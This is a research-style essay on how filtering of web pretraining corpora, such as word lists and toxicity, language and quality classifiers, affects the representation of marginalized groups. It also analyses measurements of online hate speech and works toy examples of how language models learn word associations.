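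However, the classifier is not very good. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check C4 texts it had flagged. They found features of African American Language in 45% of the texts where the classifier was 50–60% confident, but in only 23% of those where it was over 90% confident. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The real share may therefore be even lower, although a tool built on tweets could also miss African American Language in other kinds of writing. Even a perfect copy of the web would not match the share of speakers in the population, because many of them presumably switch to mainstream English when they write for strangers.

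The text that does get in often represents the variety poorly. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts showing features of the variety probably did not come from a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and some of the rest were advertising in which companies imitated the style. About 12% of the C4 documents the classifier had picked out shared passages with hip-hop lyrics. In Lopez's terms, the group is both less visible and wrongly depicted. The annotators also marked about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but that figure is unreliable because they agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict.

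Developers train language models on Wikipedia and also use it as a model of good text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues point out in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) that its editors have a persistent gender imbalance, which carries over into whom they write about. Queen Victoria is the only woman among the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) searched samples of a 2024 web crawl for people with Wikipedia entries. They found about 128,000 mentions per sample, of which 21% were of women. Their method could not find people without Wikipedia entries, so this figure reflects the imbalances of both Wikipedia and the wider web.

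### Identifying the language

Developers rarely train on a raw crawl. C4 began with 1.1 billion pages that a program had identified as English. Cleaning rules, such as those against fragments and placeholder text, reduced these to 395 million, and a list of forbidden words removed another 30 million. One cleaning rule deletes every line that does not end in a punctuation mark, which probably removes a larger share of informal writing than of edited prose, but Dodge and colleagues looked for effects on particular groups only at the word-list step.

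Developers usually identify a page's language early. A small classifier estimates the probability that the page is in English, and the developers choose a cutoff. Meta used 0.5 for its LLaMA model, while C4 required 0.99.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whom such filters affect. They collected 10.3 million websites with a page about their creators and extracted what the creators wrote about their work, interests and location. They then ran four language-identification filters and six quality filters on another page from each site. Since developers choose different cutoffs, they mostly compared the effects of removing each filter's lowest-scoring tenth of pages.

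The language filter CLD2 removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of this gap came from subject matter, because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a cluster about products and equipment that scored badly everywhere. But Asian pages still had the lowest scores from all four language filters after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. Names of people and places could cause the filters to misidentify English text as another language. The filters also assume one language per page, but many pages contained two, such as English beside a Chinese translation.

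The study found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its economic output, so these filters do not simply exclude poorer countries. It is debatable whether the loss of bilingual pages counts as socio-technical data bias or is closer to a systematic measurement error with no social cause. The study probably understates the loss, since it started from pages that one of the four programs had already scored as more likely English than not.

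### Lists of forbidden words

The crudest of the filters is C4's word list, which removes any page containing a listed word, whatever the context. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine's autocomplete from suggesting obscenities. It includes "sex" and several slurs, some of them reclaimed by the people they target.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without its blocklist filter. They sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and found that only 31% of the documents fell into largely sexual clusters. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

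They measured the list's effect on text by a group and on text about it. For text by a group, they used the dialect classifier. The list removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of white-aligned documents. Because of the classifier's errors, the 42% describes a mixture of African American writing, song lyrics and keyword lists, some of which would be no loss. But Deas and colleagues also used a separate tool that detects grammatical constructions, such as the missing verb in "he running", and the list made every feature they tracked rarer. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that the list makes African American English rarer, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

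Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 kinds of identity terms and found that words for sexual orientations were more strongly associated with removal than racial and ethnic terms. They then read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Of these, 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. So most of what the list removed here was material it was meant to remove, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

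The same list has a similar effect on newer web text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) took about 103,000 documents from a 2024 crawl and examined the sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among these, C4's list flagged 77% of sentences with transgender terms and 49% of those with cisgender terms. It also flagged 61% of sentences mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. The rate for mentions of Central Americans was 99%, so high that these sentences may come mostly from one kind of page, such as repeated sexual advertising.

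These percentages apply only to sentences that some filter had already flagged, so they do not mean that the list removes 77% of all writing about transgender people. Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate in an ordinary crawl, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

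### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is supposed to avoid the word list's mistakes by using more of the text. Developers train it on comments that people have rated as toxic or harmless. It gives each new sentence or page a score, and the developers remove whatever scores above a threshold.

The raters' judgments become part of the filter. Gururangan and colleagues cite research finding that scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, match the attitudes of conservative white women among the raters, who tend to perceive African American dialects as more toxic.

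In the samples that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested, such classifiers removed very little. The one used for Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women, three times the rate for Western men (0.3%). The researchers also found that pornographic actor was the most frequent occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and classifiers flagged, though it was not among the most frequent for Western women before filtering. Much of the gender gap may therefore reflect the removal of pornography, which is less worrying than the removal of women in general.

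The classifiers also differ in what they flag as toxic. The classifier used for the Pile, another open corpus, flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Developers who choose different classifiers therefore remove largely different text, and they seldom explain the choice in much detail.

### Quality classifiers

Quality filters usually remove far more. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish text it trusted (Wikipedia, books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) from random Common Crawl pages. The classifier was a logistic regression, like the Austrian job-centre algorithm, but it had a weight for each word or phrase on a page instead of each entry in a person's file. A page scored well if its vocabulary was typical of the trusted sources. OpenAI then sampled pages according to their scores, so low-scoring pages were less likely to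 enter the corpus but could still be included.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They chose school papers because each school could be linked to public data about its area. For 968 of the schools, they estimated how the average score varied with several local conditions. A school in a fully rural county scored 6.9 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, than an otherwise identical one in a fully urban county. The score rose by about one point with a doubling of local home values, and by about the same amount with a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a college degree.

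Each effect is small, but they add up. The estimates imply a gap of about 12 points in average score between a large school in a wealthy city district, where 60% of adults have degrees, and a rural school a quarter its size, where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. Still, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Subject matter had stronger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and elections scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, while pieces that used "I" or "you" scored about five points lower. The comparison between schools did not control for topic, so richer schools may have done better partly because their students wrote more about national politics. Poorer students' writing would be less likely to reach the corpus either way, but in that case the filter would be excluding it more for its topics than for its style.

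High scores also had little to do with quality as people usually understand it. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

Lucy and colleagues found similar preferences on ordinary websites. When their copy of the GPT-3 filter removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, it removed a third of the pages from home inspectors' sites. When it kept only the top tenth, it kept 38% of the pages from news correspondents' sites. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations generally scored lower, though the relationship was weak. They had also expected organizations to score higher than individuals, because organizations can afford editors, but nearly every filter favoured individuals. The study does not cover race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages.

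Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment allows a direct comparison of the filter types. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities such as African Americans. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives women's share of the remaining mentions.

| Filter | Western men removed | Western women removed | Post-colonial men removed | Post-colonial women removed | Women's share afterwards |
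| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | – | 21.5% |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier examined how filtering affects mentions of well-known people. The filters aimed at harmful text affected women most, but the quality filters removed far more mentions and affected men most. Stranisci and Hardmeier set the second result aside because quality filters are bad at finding toxic text, and they conclude that filtering affects women most. The reason for a removal doesn't matter to the make-up of the corpus, though, and a developer who used only the Reddit-based filter would end up with a slightly larger share of mentions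 of women. Because the study counts mentions, it doesn't measure how much writing by women survives.

The quality filters left most of the toxic text in place. The Wikipedia-based filter kept about 85% of all sentences but over 90% of those that other filters had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a somewhat larger share of what was left.

### FineWeb, Dolma and other recent corpora

Filters have changed since C4 and GPT-3. FineWeb, an English corpus from the company Hugging Face, has about 15 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-Edu is a more strictly filtered version. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes how FineWeb-Edu's developers had a large language model, Llama 3, rate sample pages for educational value, then trained a small model on the ratings to score the rest. A language model's ratings have thus replaced the reference collection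 of trusted texts.

Deas and colleagues show most clearly how this affects African American Language. The table lists the share of documents in some of their corpora that the dialect classifier assigned to it.

| Corpus | Share of documents |
| --- | --- |
| C4 without its word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| Dolma, used for the first OLMo model | 0.12% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
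| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

African American Language's share of FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of its share of FineWeb. An educational filter will remove song lyrics and casual conversation, and it should remove lists of rappers' names. But a model trained mainly on such a corpus would have almost no African American Language of any kind in its training data.

It is less clear whether the share fell in the successors to the first Dolma. Deas and colleagues report 0.02% for the main data behind OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's next model, which would be a sharp fall, but the document counts in the same table imply about 0.13%, or no real change. Their audit does not cover later releases.

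They also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages classified as African American or white mainstream English, and 13 gave lower scores to the pages classified as African American English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, which is surprising given how Wikipedia-like filters treated rural school papers. The test included only pages on which the dialect classifier was at least 80% confident. In that range, the native speakers who checked C4 had found real features of African American English in fewer than a third of texts, so some of the 13 filters may simply have been removing junk.

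A further test compared sources of African American Language. Most of the filters scored transcripts of natural conversation above tweets and song lyrics. Deas and colleagues suggest that, because such transcripts are rare online, the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. If so, developers could not solve the problem just by loosening the filters' thresholds.

Outside English, filtering can quickly use up the supply of text. *FineWeb2* (2025) adapts one processing method to more than 1,000 languages, and native speakers inspected some of the results. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trains small models on the best-scoring parts of FineWeb2. When the researchers kept only the top 10% of the Arabic text, they had to repeat it ten times to have enough. A single "Arabic" category also combines varieties as different as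 Egyptian and Gulf Arabic, so a large total can hide a shortage of either.

All of these audits cover corpora that anyone can download. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about filtering. The report on DeepSeek-V3 mentioned no filter for harmful text, and Google's report on its Gemma models described filtering only in general terms. Outsiders cannot check whether commercial developers' filters are better or worse than C4's.

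### The case for filtering

No developer could sensibly train on everything, because a raw crawl is full of repeated boilerplate, stray computer code, pornography and hate speech. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used a language model to label low-quality lines in a sample of FineWeb, then trained a classifier on those labels to remove such lines from a larger part. Small models trained on the cleaned text did better on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, with up to 25% less data. The researchers had not yet compared this with removing lines at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right lines.

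Filtering can also protect marginalized groups. Deas and colleagues found that C4's word list, despite its faults, lowered the proportion of texts that their annotators considered inappropriate or stereotyped. Exclusion is not always a harm, since some writers would rather not have their work used for training, as Lucy and colleagues note. Deas and colleagues also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English, so people may want a model to understand their variety of English without imitating it.

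The evidence is therefore mostly against particular filters, especially word lists. Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using word lists to filter web corpora. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish how often each filter flags text about different groups, and to consult members of those groups about how a corpus represents them. Publishing these rates takes little work, and Dolma's developers did something similar when they tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. Consultation is harder, because members of a group can disagree too. The two students who judged the 500 sentences wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work because they objectified the workers, and to keep others because removing them would make the workers invisible.

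## Hateful text about marginalized groups

Filters leave some hateful text in any large web corpus, and Elsafoury and Hartmann attribute much of the bias they measure to such text. They argue that most hate speech targets marginalized groups, that developers train some language models on text containing it, and that those models learn to link the groups with hate.

Testing the third premise properly requires training models on corpora that differ in how much hate they contain and comparing the results, because many things besides hateful posts could produce the same link. Neither work that Elsafoury and Hartmann cite here does this. One compares ready-made word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), and the other audits commercial content-moderation services. According to *Thesis Distillation*, the first work found that embeddings built from Wikipedia linked LGBTQ terms with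 profanity slightly more closely than embeddings built from the message boards 4chan and 8chan did. For words about women, however, the message-board embeddings scored twice as high.

The other two premises are about people and text, so researchers can check them without training a model.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

Elsafoury and Hartmann took their 70% figure for the first premise from a United Nations web page, *Targets of hate*. The page repeats the figure from *Minority issues* (2021), a report by Fernand de Varennes, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on minority issues. According to the report, in places with separate data on different groups, "approximately 70 per cent or more" of the targets of hate speech on social media or of hate crimes tended to belong to minorities.

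The sentence has no footnote and does not name the places. It also combines hate speech with hate crimes, which include assaults and vandalism, and these leave no text for a crawler to copy. De Varennes regrets that a computer failure caused a significant loss of data while the report was being prepared.

Two statistics later in the report may help explain the headline figure. The first concerns hate crimes rather than text. More than 76% of the hate crimes in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's 2018 data involved Jewish, Muslim, Roma and other ethnic and religious minorities. The second comes from Equality Labs, which sorted hateful Facebook posts from India and found that 37% were Islamophobic, 13% targeted caste minorities and 9% targeted other religious minorities, for a total of 59%, somewhat less than the headline figure.

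De Varennes's report also covers different groups: it is about national, ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities, while Elsafoury and Hartmann include women, LGBTQIA+ people, disabled people and refugees. The UN page discusses women, migrants and LGBTQI+ people under separate headings, outside the 70%. The true share may therefore be higher for the wider category. In the Indian data, another 13% of posts targeted gender or sexuality, which would raise the total from 59% to 72%. The 70% figure is probably not far off for some countries, but it is weak evidence because it is a rough summary of unnamed data.

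### One day on Twitter

Better evidence comes from *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which used an existing collection of all 375 million public tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, each collected about ten minutes after it appeared. The study drew random samples of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three annotators labelled each sampled tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

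The most common targets were political, racial and gender groups. In the German sample, political hate made up as much as 66% of the total. One example is a tweet that calls the Greens, who were then part of Germany's government, vermin. In India, 41% of hate concerned religion, and most of that targeted Muslims. The Arabic sample contained no political hate.

A later audit, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), used tweets from the same day but a narrower definition. Annotators labelled 540,000 tweets according to Twitter's own policy, which covered attacks on people for characteristics such as race, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Under this policy, an insult to a political party counted as offensive but not hateful. On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. These tweets most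 often attacked people for their race, ethnicity or national origin, followed by gender.

Whether the first premise holds therefore depends partly on how hate is defined. If political hate counts, the premise fails for the German sample, where at most about a third of hate can have had other targets. If it doesn't count, every hateful tweet attacks someone for a protected characteristic, because annotators excluded the rest. Even then, "gender" covers attacks on men as well as women, and "religion" covers attacks on majority faiths. Most of the attacks probably target the weaker group, but these categories do not show whether they do.

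*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) lists the eight groups that hateful posts most often targeted in a labelled collection of 27,665 posts from Gab, a fringe platform known for unregulated speech. They are women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, African Americans and gay people, along with two political groups, communists and liberals.

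### A few accounts or many

If a few people write most of the abuse, a corpus could make a population look more hostile than it is. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock et al., 2022), which collected 2.2 billion comments posted over 18 months and scored the English ones with the toxicity classifier Perspective. It classed an account as abusive if even one of its comments scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity. By that definition, 929,000 accounts were abusive, or 3.1% of those that posted.

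*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to argue that small, highly active groups produce most harmful content. But Kumar and colleagues counted toxic comments only from accounts that had crossed the 0.9 line, so the finding that those accounts wrote all of the toxic comments is true by definition. They excluded other accounts because, when they checked high-scoring comments from those accounts by hand, at most 29% were really toxic.

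Lee and colleagues also reran the count with lower thresholds, and the share of accounts with at least one toxic comment rose quickly.

| Severe-toxicity score a comment had to exceed | Share of accounts with at least one such comment |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 20.6% |
| 0.6 | 29.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.1% |

The lower rows include many comments that are mild or that the classifier misjudged, so it would be wrong to conclude that a third of Reddit is severely abusive. But the 3% figure depends on the choice of threshold as much as on people's behaviour.

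Even among the 929,000 accounts, toxicity was not very concentrated. Kumar and colleagues attribute 71% of the toxic comments to occasional abusers, who wrote only a handful each and made up 71% of the abusive accounts. Results from other platforms are mixed. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) found at least one toxic tweet from over 40% of users in its two datasets, and concluded that toxicity was dispersed among many mildly toxic people. The most active users had a lower share of toxic tweets than the rest. On news sites, though, *Measuring and Characterizing Hate Speech on News Websites* (2020) found that heavy commenters were more likely to post hateful comments.

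The Reddit data clearly show that some accounts write far more than others. The abusive accounts produced 33.3% of all comments, toxic or not. Based on the published totals, that is about 600 comments per abusive account, compared with about 40 for each other account. Only about 2.5% of the abusive accounts' comments were toxic, so some of these accounts may have met the "at least one" test mainly because they wrote so much.

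A corpus samples comments rather than people, so a prolific writer has about fifteen times the influence of an ordinary one, which makes the corpus a poor measure of public opinion. Whether it overstates hostility depends on whether prolific writers dislike marginalized groups more than quieter people do, and the researchers in these studies did not ask them. Toxicity is also an imprecise measure of such dislike. Kumar and colleagues estimate that 63.4% of toxic comments were insults and only 14.2% attacked someone's identity. Since toxic comments were 0.8% of the total, identity attacks were roughly 0.1% of all comments.

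Harassment could also skew the corpus by silencing its targets. The UN page cites a finding that online abuse often makes women censor themselves, post less or leave a platform, but these studies do not measure how much writing a corpus loses as a result.

Moderation removes little hateful text, at least on Twitter. Tonneau and colleagues found that about 80% of the hateful tweets from the sampled day were still online five months later. Hateful tweets had disappeared only slightly more often than harmless ones, so they made up almost the same share of the tweets that remained.

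### Which models learned from social media

The second premise is that developers train language models on this material. Elsafoury and Hartmann claim this only for "some" models, and the training data they describe fits the premise poorly. BERT and ALBERT, two of the English masked models they tested, were trained on a collection of books and English Wikipedia, together about 3.3 billion words. Neither source is a social-media platform, so BERT's associations did not come from a large number of hateful posts. Yet BERT had the highest average bias score of the English masked models, and XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained on Wikipedia and Common Crawl, scored lower.

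The Arabic models were trained on news, Wikipedia and Common Crawl. A crawl of the public web can include forums and comment pages, so the training data for some of these models may include social media text, though Elsafoury and Hartmann do not say how much.

The models most openly built on social media are the older word embeddings in Elsafoury's thesis. Their training data included tweets, 4chan and 8chan posts, and entries from Urban Dictionary, a slang dictionary written by its users. These embeddings are research tools, quite far from a chat assistant. GPT-3 used Reddit, at least in its quality filter, as a source of links to web pages, and those links don't show how people talked in the comments. Outsiders cannot inspect the training corpus of GPT-4, which Elsafoury and Hartmann also tested. The premise may well be true of commercial models, but it currently rests on inference from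 what the web contains.

### Counting hate in a web corpus

In 2021, Alexandra Luccioni and Joseph Viviano published an analysis of undesirable content, including hateful text, in Common Crawl. Later projects cover newer corpora. For example, *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) indexes FineWeb so that people can search it for problematic content.

The simplest way to count hateful text is to search for phrases. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that toxic content remains in most pretraining datasets after developers have blocked certain websites and bad words. It proposes a "report card" for each corpus, with the number of harmful phrases from a fixed list per million tokens. Anyone can repeat such a search, but it misses abuse that avoids the listed phrases, and it also counts articles that quote them.

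A classifier can take more of the text into account. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft, examines Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and introduces HarmFormer, a model for filtering harmful pages. HarmFormer sorts pages by intent, putting "topical" and "toxic" pages in separate classes. This distinction is sensible because a history of lynching and a call for lynching share much of their vocabulary.

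A reported rate of hateful text means little unless readers know how hateful text was defined and what tool was used to detect it. The rates reported in the studies of social media and news comments vary widely.

| Study | Text | What counted | Who or what decided | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tonneau and colleagues, 2026 | Tweets in eight languages | Attacks on protected groups | Human annotators | 0.29% |
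| Tonneau and colleagues, 2024 | Tweets from the same day, in eight languages and four countries | The same, plus attacks on political groups | Human annotators | 0.7% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Reddit comments | Severe toxicity of any kind | Perspective | 0.8% |
| *Measuring and Characterizing Hate Speech on News Websites* | Comments by account holders | Hateful comments | Presumably software, given some 125 million comments | 7.6% |

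Commenters on news sites may really be nastier than people on Twitter, but a 26-fold difference probably owes a lot to the measurement.

The basic difficulty is that hate is rare. Let $p$ be the true share of hateful text, $s$ the share of it that a detector catches, and $f$ the share of other text that the detector flags by mistake. The detector then reports a rate of

$$r = sp + f(1-p).$$

When $p$ is well under 1%, the second term can easily be larger than the first. In the 2026 Twitter audit, Tonneau and colleagues scored every tweet with the best available classifier for its language, and about half of the hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%. If a researcher flagged that top 3.2% as hateful, the reported rate would be eleven times the true rate of 0.29%, half of the hateful tweets would be missed, and only about one in 22 flagged tweets would be hateful.

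In principle the researcher could correct for this by solving the equation for $p$. Here $s$ is 0.5 and $f$ is about 3.1%, but if the researcher believed $f$ was 2.5%, the corrected rate would be about 1.5%, still five times too high. Few people know a classifier's error rate on random web text to within half a percentage point.

Detectors score much better on published tests than on random tweets. In *HateDay*, the models' average precision, a measure of how well their scores separate hate from everything else, was 87% on purpose-built test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9% on random tweets. The models most often confused hate with ordinary swearing. In the 2026 audit, the large language model GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate, but only by flagging a great many harmless tweets. Newer models may do better, but the human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, which limits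 how much any model can improve.

The errors also differ between groups. In most of the *HateDay* samples, the hateful tweets that detectors missed were disproportionately about politics and gender, and comparatively few were about race and religion. An automated count of targets would therefore overstate the share of online hate that is about race and religion, which would bias the count in favour of the first premise, that online hate mostly targets minorities.

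Human labels can err in the other direction. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues asked 857 Americans to judge 56 disputed posts from Gab and to rate the competence of the groups mentioned in them on an eight-point scale. For each additional point of perceived competence, participants labelled about 3% more posts as hate speech. Hate speech against groups seen as less competent may therefore be undercounted. The effect is small, but classifiers trained on human labels can reproduce this bias across a whole corpus.

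A web page with 200 comments, one of them hateful, may count as a hateful page even though nearly all of its words are harmless. Rates of hateful text per page are therefore not comparable with rates per token, and language models are trained on tokens.

Even a very low rate of hateful text can add up to a lot in a large corpus. If 0.1% of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens were hateful, that would be 15 billion tokens, several times the size of BERT's training corpus.

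### How identity words come to stand in abusive passages

The 70% figure, if correct, is the share of hate that targets minorities. For a model that predicts the words around a group's name, a different number matters, namely the share of the group's mentions that are hateful. If $H$ means that a post is hateful and $G$ that it mentions the group, Bayes' theorem connects the two:

$$P(H \mid G) = \frac{P(G \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(G)}.$$

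The percentage of a group's mentions that are hateful depends on how often people mention the group at all, which can reverse the comparison between groups. In a hypothetical set of a million posts, 3,000 are hateful, of which 2,100 attack a minority and 300 attack the majority. If 42,000 posts mention the minority, 5% of its mentions are hateful. Writers seldom name the majority because readers take it for granted, so perhaps only 3,000 posts mention it, and 10% of those are hateful. A mention of the majority is then twice as likely to be hateful, even though the minority receives 70% of the hate.

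The same arithmetic can work against a minority whose name rarely comes up in neutral conversation. A 2018 study by Lucas Dixon and colleagues is the standard example. As Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues summarize it, so much hate speech mentions the word "gay" that classifiers trained on such data are prone to label the sentence "I am gay" as hateful. The word appears mostly in abusive examples, so a classifier can reduce its errors on the training data by treating it as a warning sign, without having any rule about gay people. Some of those examples may not concern gay people, since "gay" is also a common playground insult.

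Audits of web corpora are partly circular when the detector they use has learned to associate gay people with hate. The detector flags harmless pages about gay people, so the audit reports more hate about them than there is. The text could then be mistaken for evidence of an association that came from the detector's training.

Counting how often two words appear in the same sentence or passage avoids the classifier but merges several kinds of text. In direct abuse, the writer means the insult, as in a Spanish tweet in *HateDay* that calls Venezuelans useless. A report of abuse repeats such words to document the abuse. The UN report on minorities describes Facebook posts in Assam that call Bengali immigrants "criminals", "rapists" and "pigs", and a program that counts word pairs would register all three words as links between Bengalis and abuse.

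Counter-speech has the same effect, because people who object to a slur usually have to repeat it or name its target. One of the harmless tweets that a *HateDay* classifier scored as highly hateful asked whether a certain political scientist was the one who had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others were replies whose meaning depended on a conversation missing from the classifier's input.

Slurs are harder to handle because the name itself is hostile. A count of a group's neutral name leaves out posts that use only the slur, so it can miss some of the worst abuse. Members of the group may also use the word among themselves without hostility, as with the reclaimed slurs on C4's word list. A word's meaning can also vary by country. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *From Languages to Geographies* that a short form of "Pakistani" is neutral in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain. They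 surveyed 75 hate-speech datasets and found that the English ones heavily overrepresent American and British authors, so a detector trained on them may well apply the British meaning to a Pakistani's post.

A group's name can also appear in hostile contexts that aren't hateful. Elsafoury and Hartmann found high bias scores for "Catholic" and "Protestant" in English masked models, although both are dominant groups in their study. They found some mentions of these groups in Wikipedia passages on the conflict in Ireland, and some mentions of "Caucasian" in entries about eugenics. They speculate that such contexts are partly to blame, but leave a full analysis of Wikipedia's text to others. If they are right, accurate history can place a group's name among violent words just as abuse does, and a model trained on a corpus with no hateful posts could still learn some of the associations they attribute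 to hate speech.

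## How training turns word patterns into associations

Training lowers the model's average penalty on the words in the corpus, whatever the writers' reasons for using them, so it treats abuse, reports of abuse and counter-speech alike. A small invented corpus shows how training turns counts into probabilities.

Suppose the corpus consists of 1,000 short passages that mention group A and 100,000 that mention group B. A single word, either abusive or harmless, follows each name. The word is abusive in 100 of the passages about A and 1,000 of those about B. B therefore receives ten times as much abuse as A, but 10% of A's mentions are abusive, compared with 1% of B's.

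### Why a model learns the proportions

Averaged over all the passages about one group, the penalty (the negative logarithm of each word's probability) is the cross-entropy between the corpus and the model. Let $q$ be the share of the group's mentions that an abusive word follows, and $p$ the model's probability for such a word. The average penalty is then

$$\ell(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p).$$

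The slope of this curve is $-\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p}$, which is zero only at $p = q$. For group A, where $q$ is 0.1, a model that gives abuse a probability of 1% has an average penalty of 0.47, and one that gives it a probability of 50% has a penalty of 0.69. The penalty is lowest, at 0.33, when the probability is 10%.

The individual training steps lead to the same result. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each word and converts the scores into probabilities. After each passage, training raises the score of the word that occurred and lowers the others, with larger corrections when the model was further off. If the model gives abuse a probability of 1% after A's name, each of the 100 abusive passages raises the score for abuse by 0.99 units and each of the 900 harmless ones lowers it by 0.01, for a net rise of 90 units. At a probability of 10%, the upward and downward corrections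 each total 90 units and cancel out.

Real vocabularies have many thousands of words, but the same reasoning applies. If $q(w)$ is the share of cases in which word $w$ follows some context, then

$$-\sum_w q(w)\log p(w) = H(q) + D(q \,\|\, p).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. Training can therefore reduce only the divergence $D(q \,\|\, p)$, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the corpus proportions and positive otherwise.

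Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, studied which solution the standard training procedure reaches when several would do equally well. In a simplified model with fixed numerical descriptions of contexts, training brings the difference between two words' scores to the logarithm of their odds in the data, provided both words occur in the context. For abusive against harmless words, this difference is −2.2 after A's name and −4.6 after B's. Real language models also learn their descriptions of contexts, so this result does not cover them, but their training has the same target.

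Masked language models have a similar objective, but they predict missing words from the words on both sides. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), a survey of bias measures, notes that these predictions rely on co-occurrence, and that this is how the models also pick up stereotypes from their training data.

Training works the same way for each of Lopez's kinds of data bias. It moves the model towards 10% whether that figure is accurate or comes from a skewed crawl.

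### Two ways to count abuse

A common measure of how strongly two words go together is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(g, a) = \log_2 \frac{P(g, a)}{P(g)\,P(a)} = \log_2 \frac{P(a \mid g)}{P(a)}.$$

Here $g$ is a mention of the group and $a$ is an abusive word. Abusive words follow 1,100 of the 101,000 names in the toy corpus, so the overall rate is about 1.09%.

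| Group | Mentions | Abusive mentions | Share of all abuse | Abuse rate | PMI with abuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 10% | 3.2 bits |
| B | 100,000 | 1,000 | 91% | 1% | −0.1 bits |

Each bit represents a doubling, so 3.2 bits means that abuse follows A's name about nine times as often as expected by chance. B receives most of the abuse, but B's value is slightly negative because B's own passages largely determine the overall rate.

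Whether the rate of abuse or the total number of abusive passages matters more depends on how people use the model. If a user's prompt names the group, a perfectly trained model will continue with abuse ten times as often for A as for B. If the model writes passages from scratch in the proportions of its corpus, it will produce ten abusive passages about B for every one about A. Bias tests nearly always supply the group's name, so they measure the rate.

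PMI is unreliable for very rare names. A group mentioned only once, in an abusive sentence, would get about 6.5 bits, twice A's value.

### A blocklist that raises the rate

Suppose the developers filter the data with a list of forbidden words. The filter removes 50 of the 100 abusive passages about A, but also 600 of the 900 harmless ones, perhaps because members of the group use a reclaimed slur among themselves. It removes nothing about B. That leaves 350 mentions of A, 50 of them abusive, so the abusive share rises from 10% to 14%. A's PMI with abuse rises from 3.2 to 3.8 bits.

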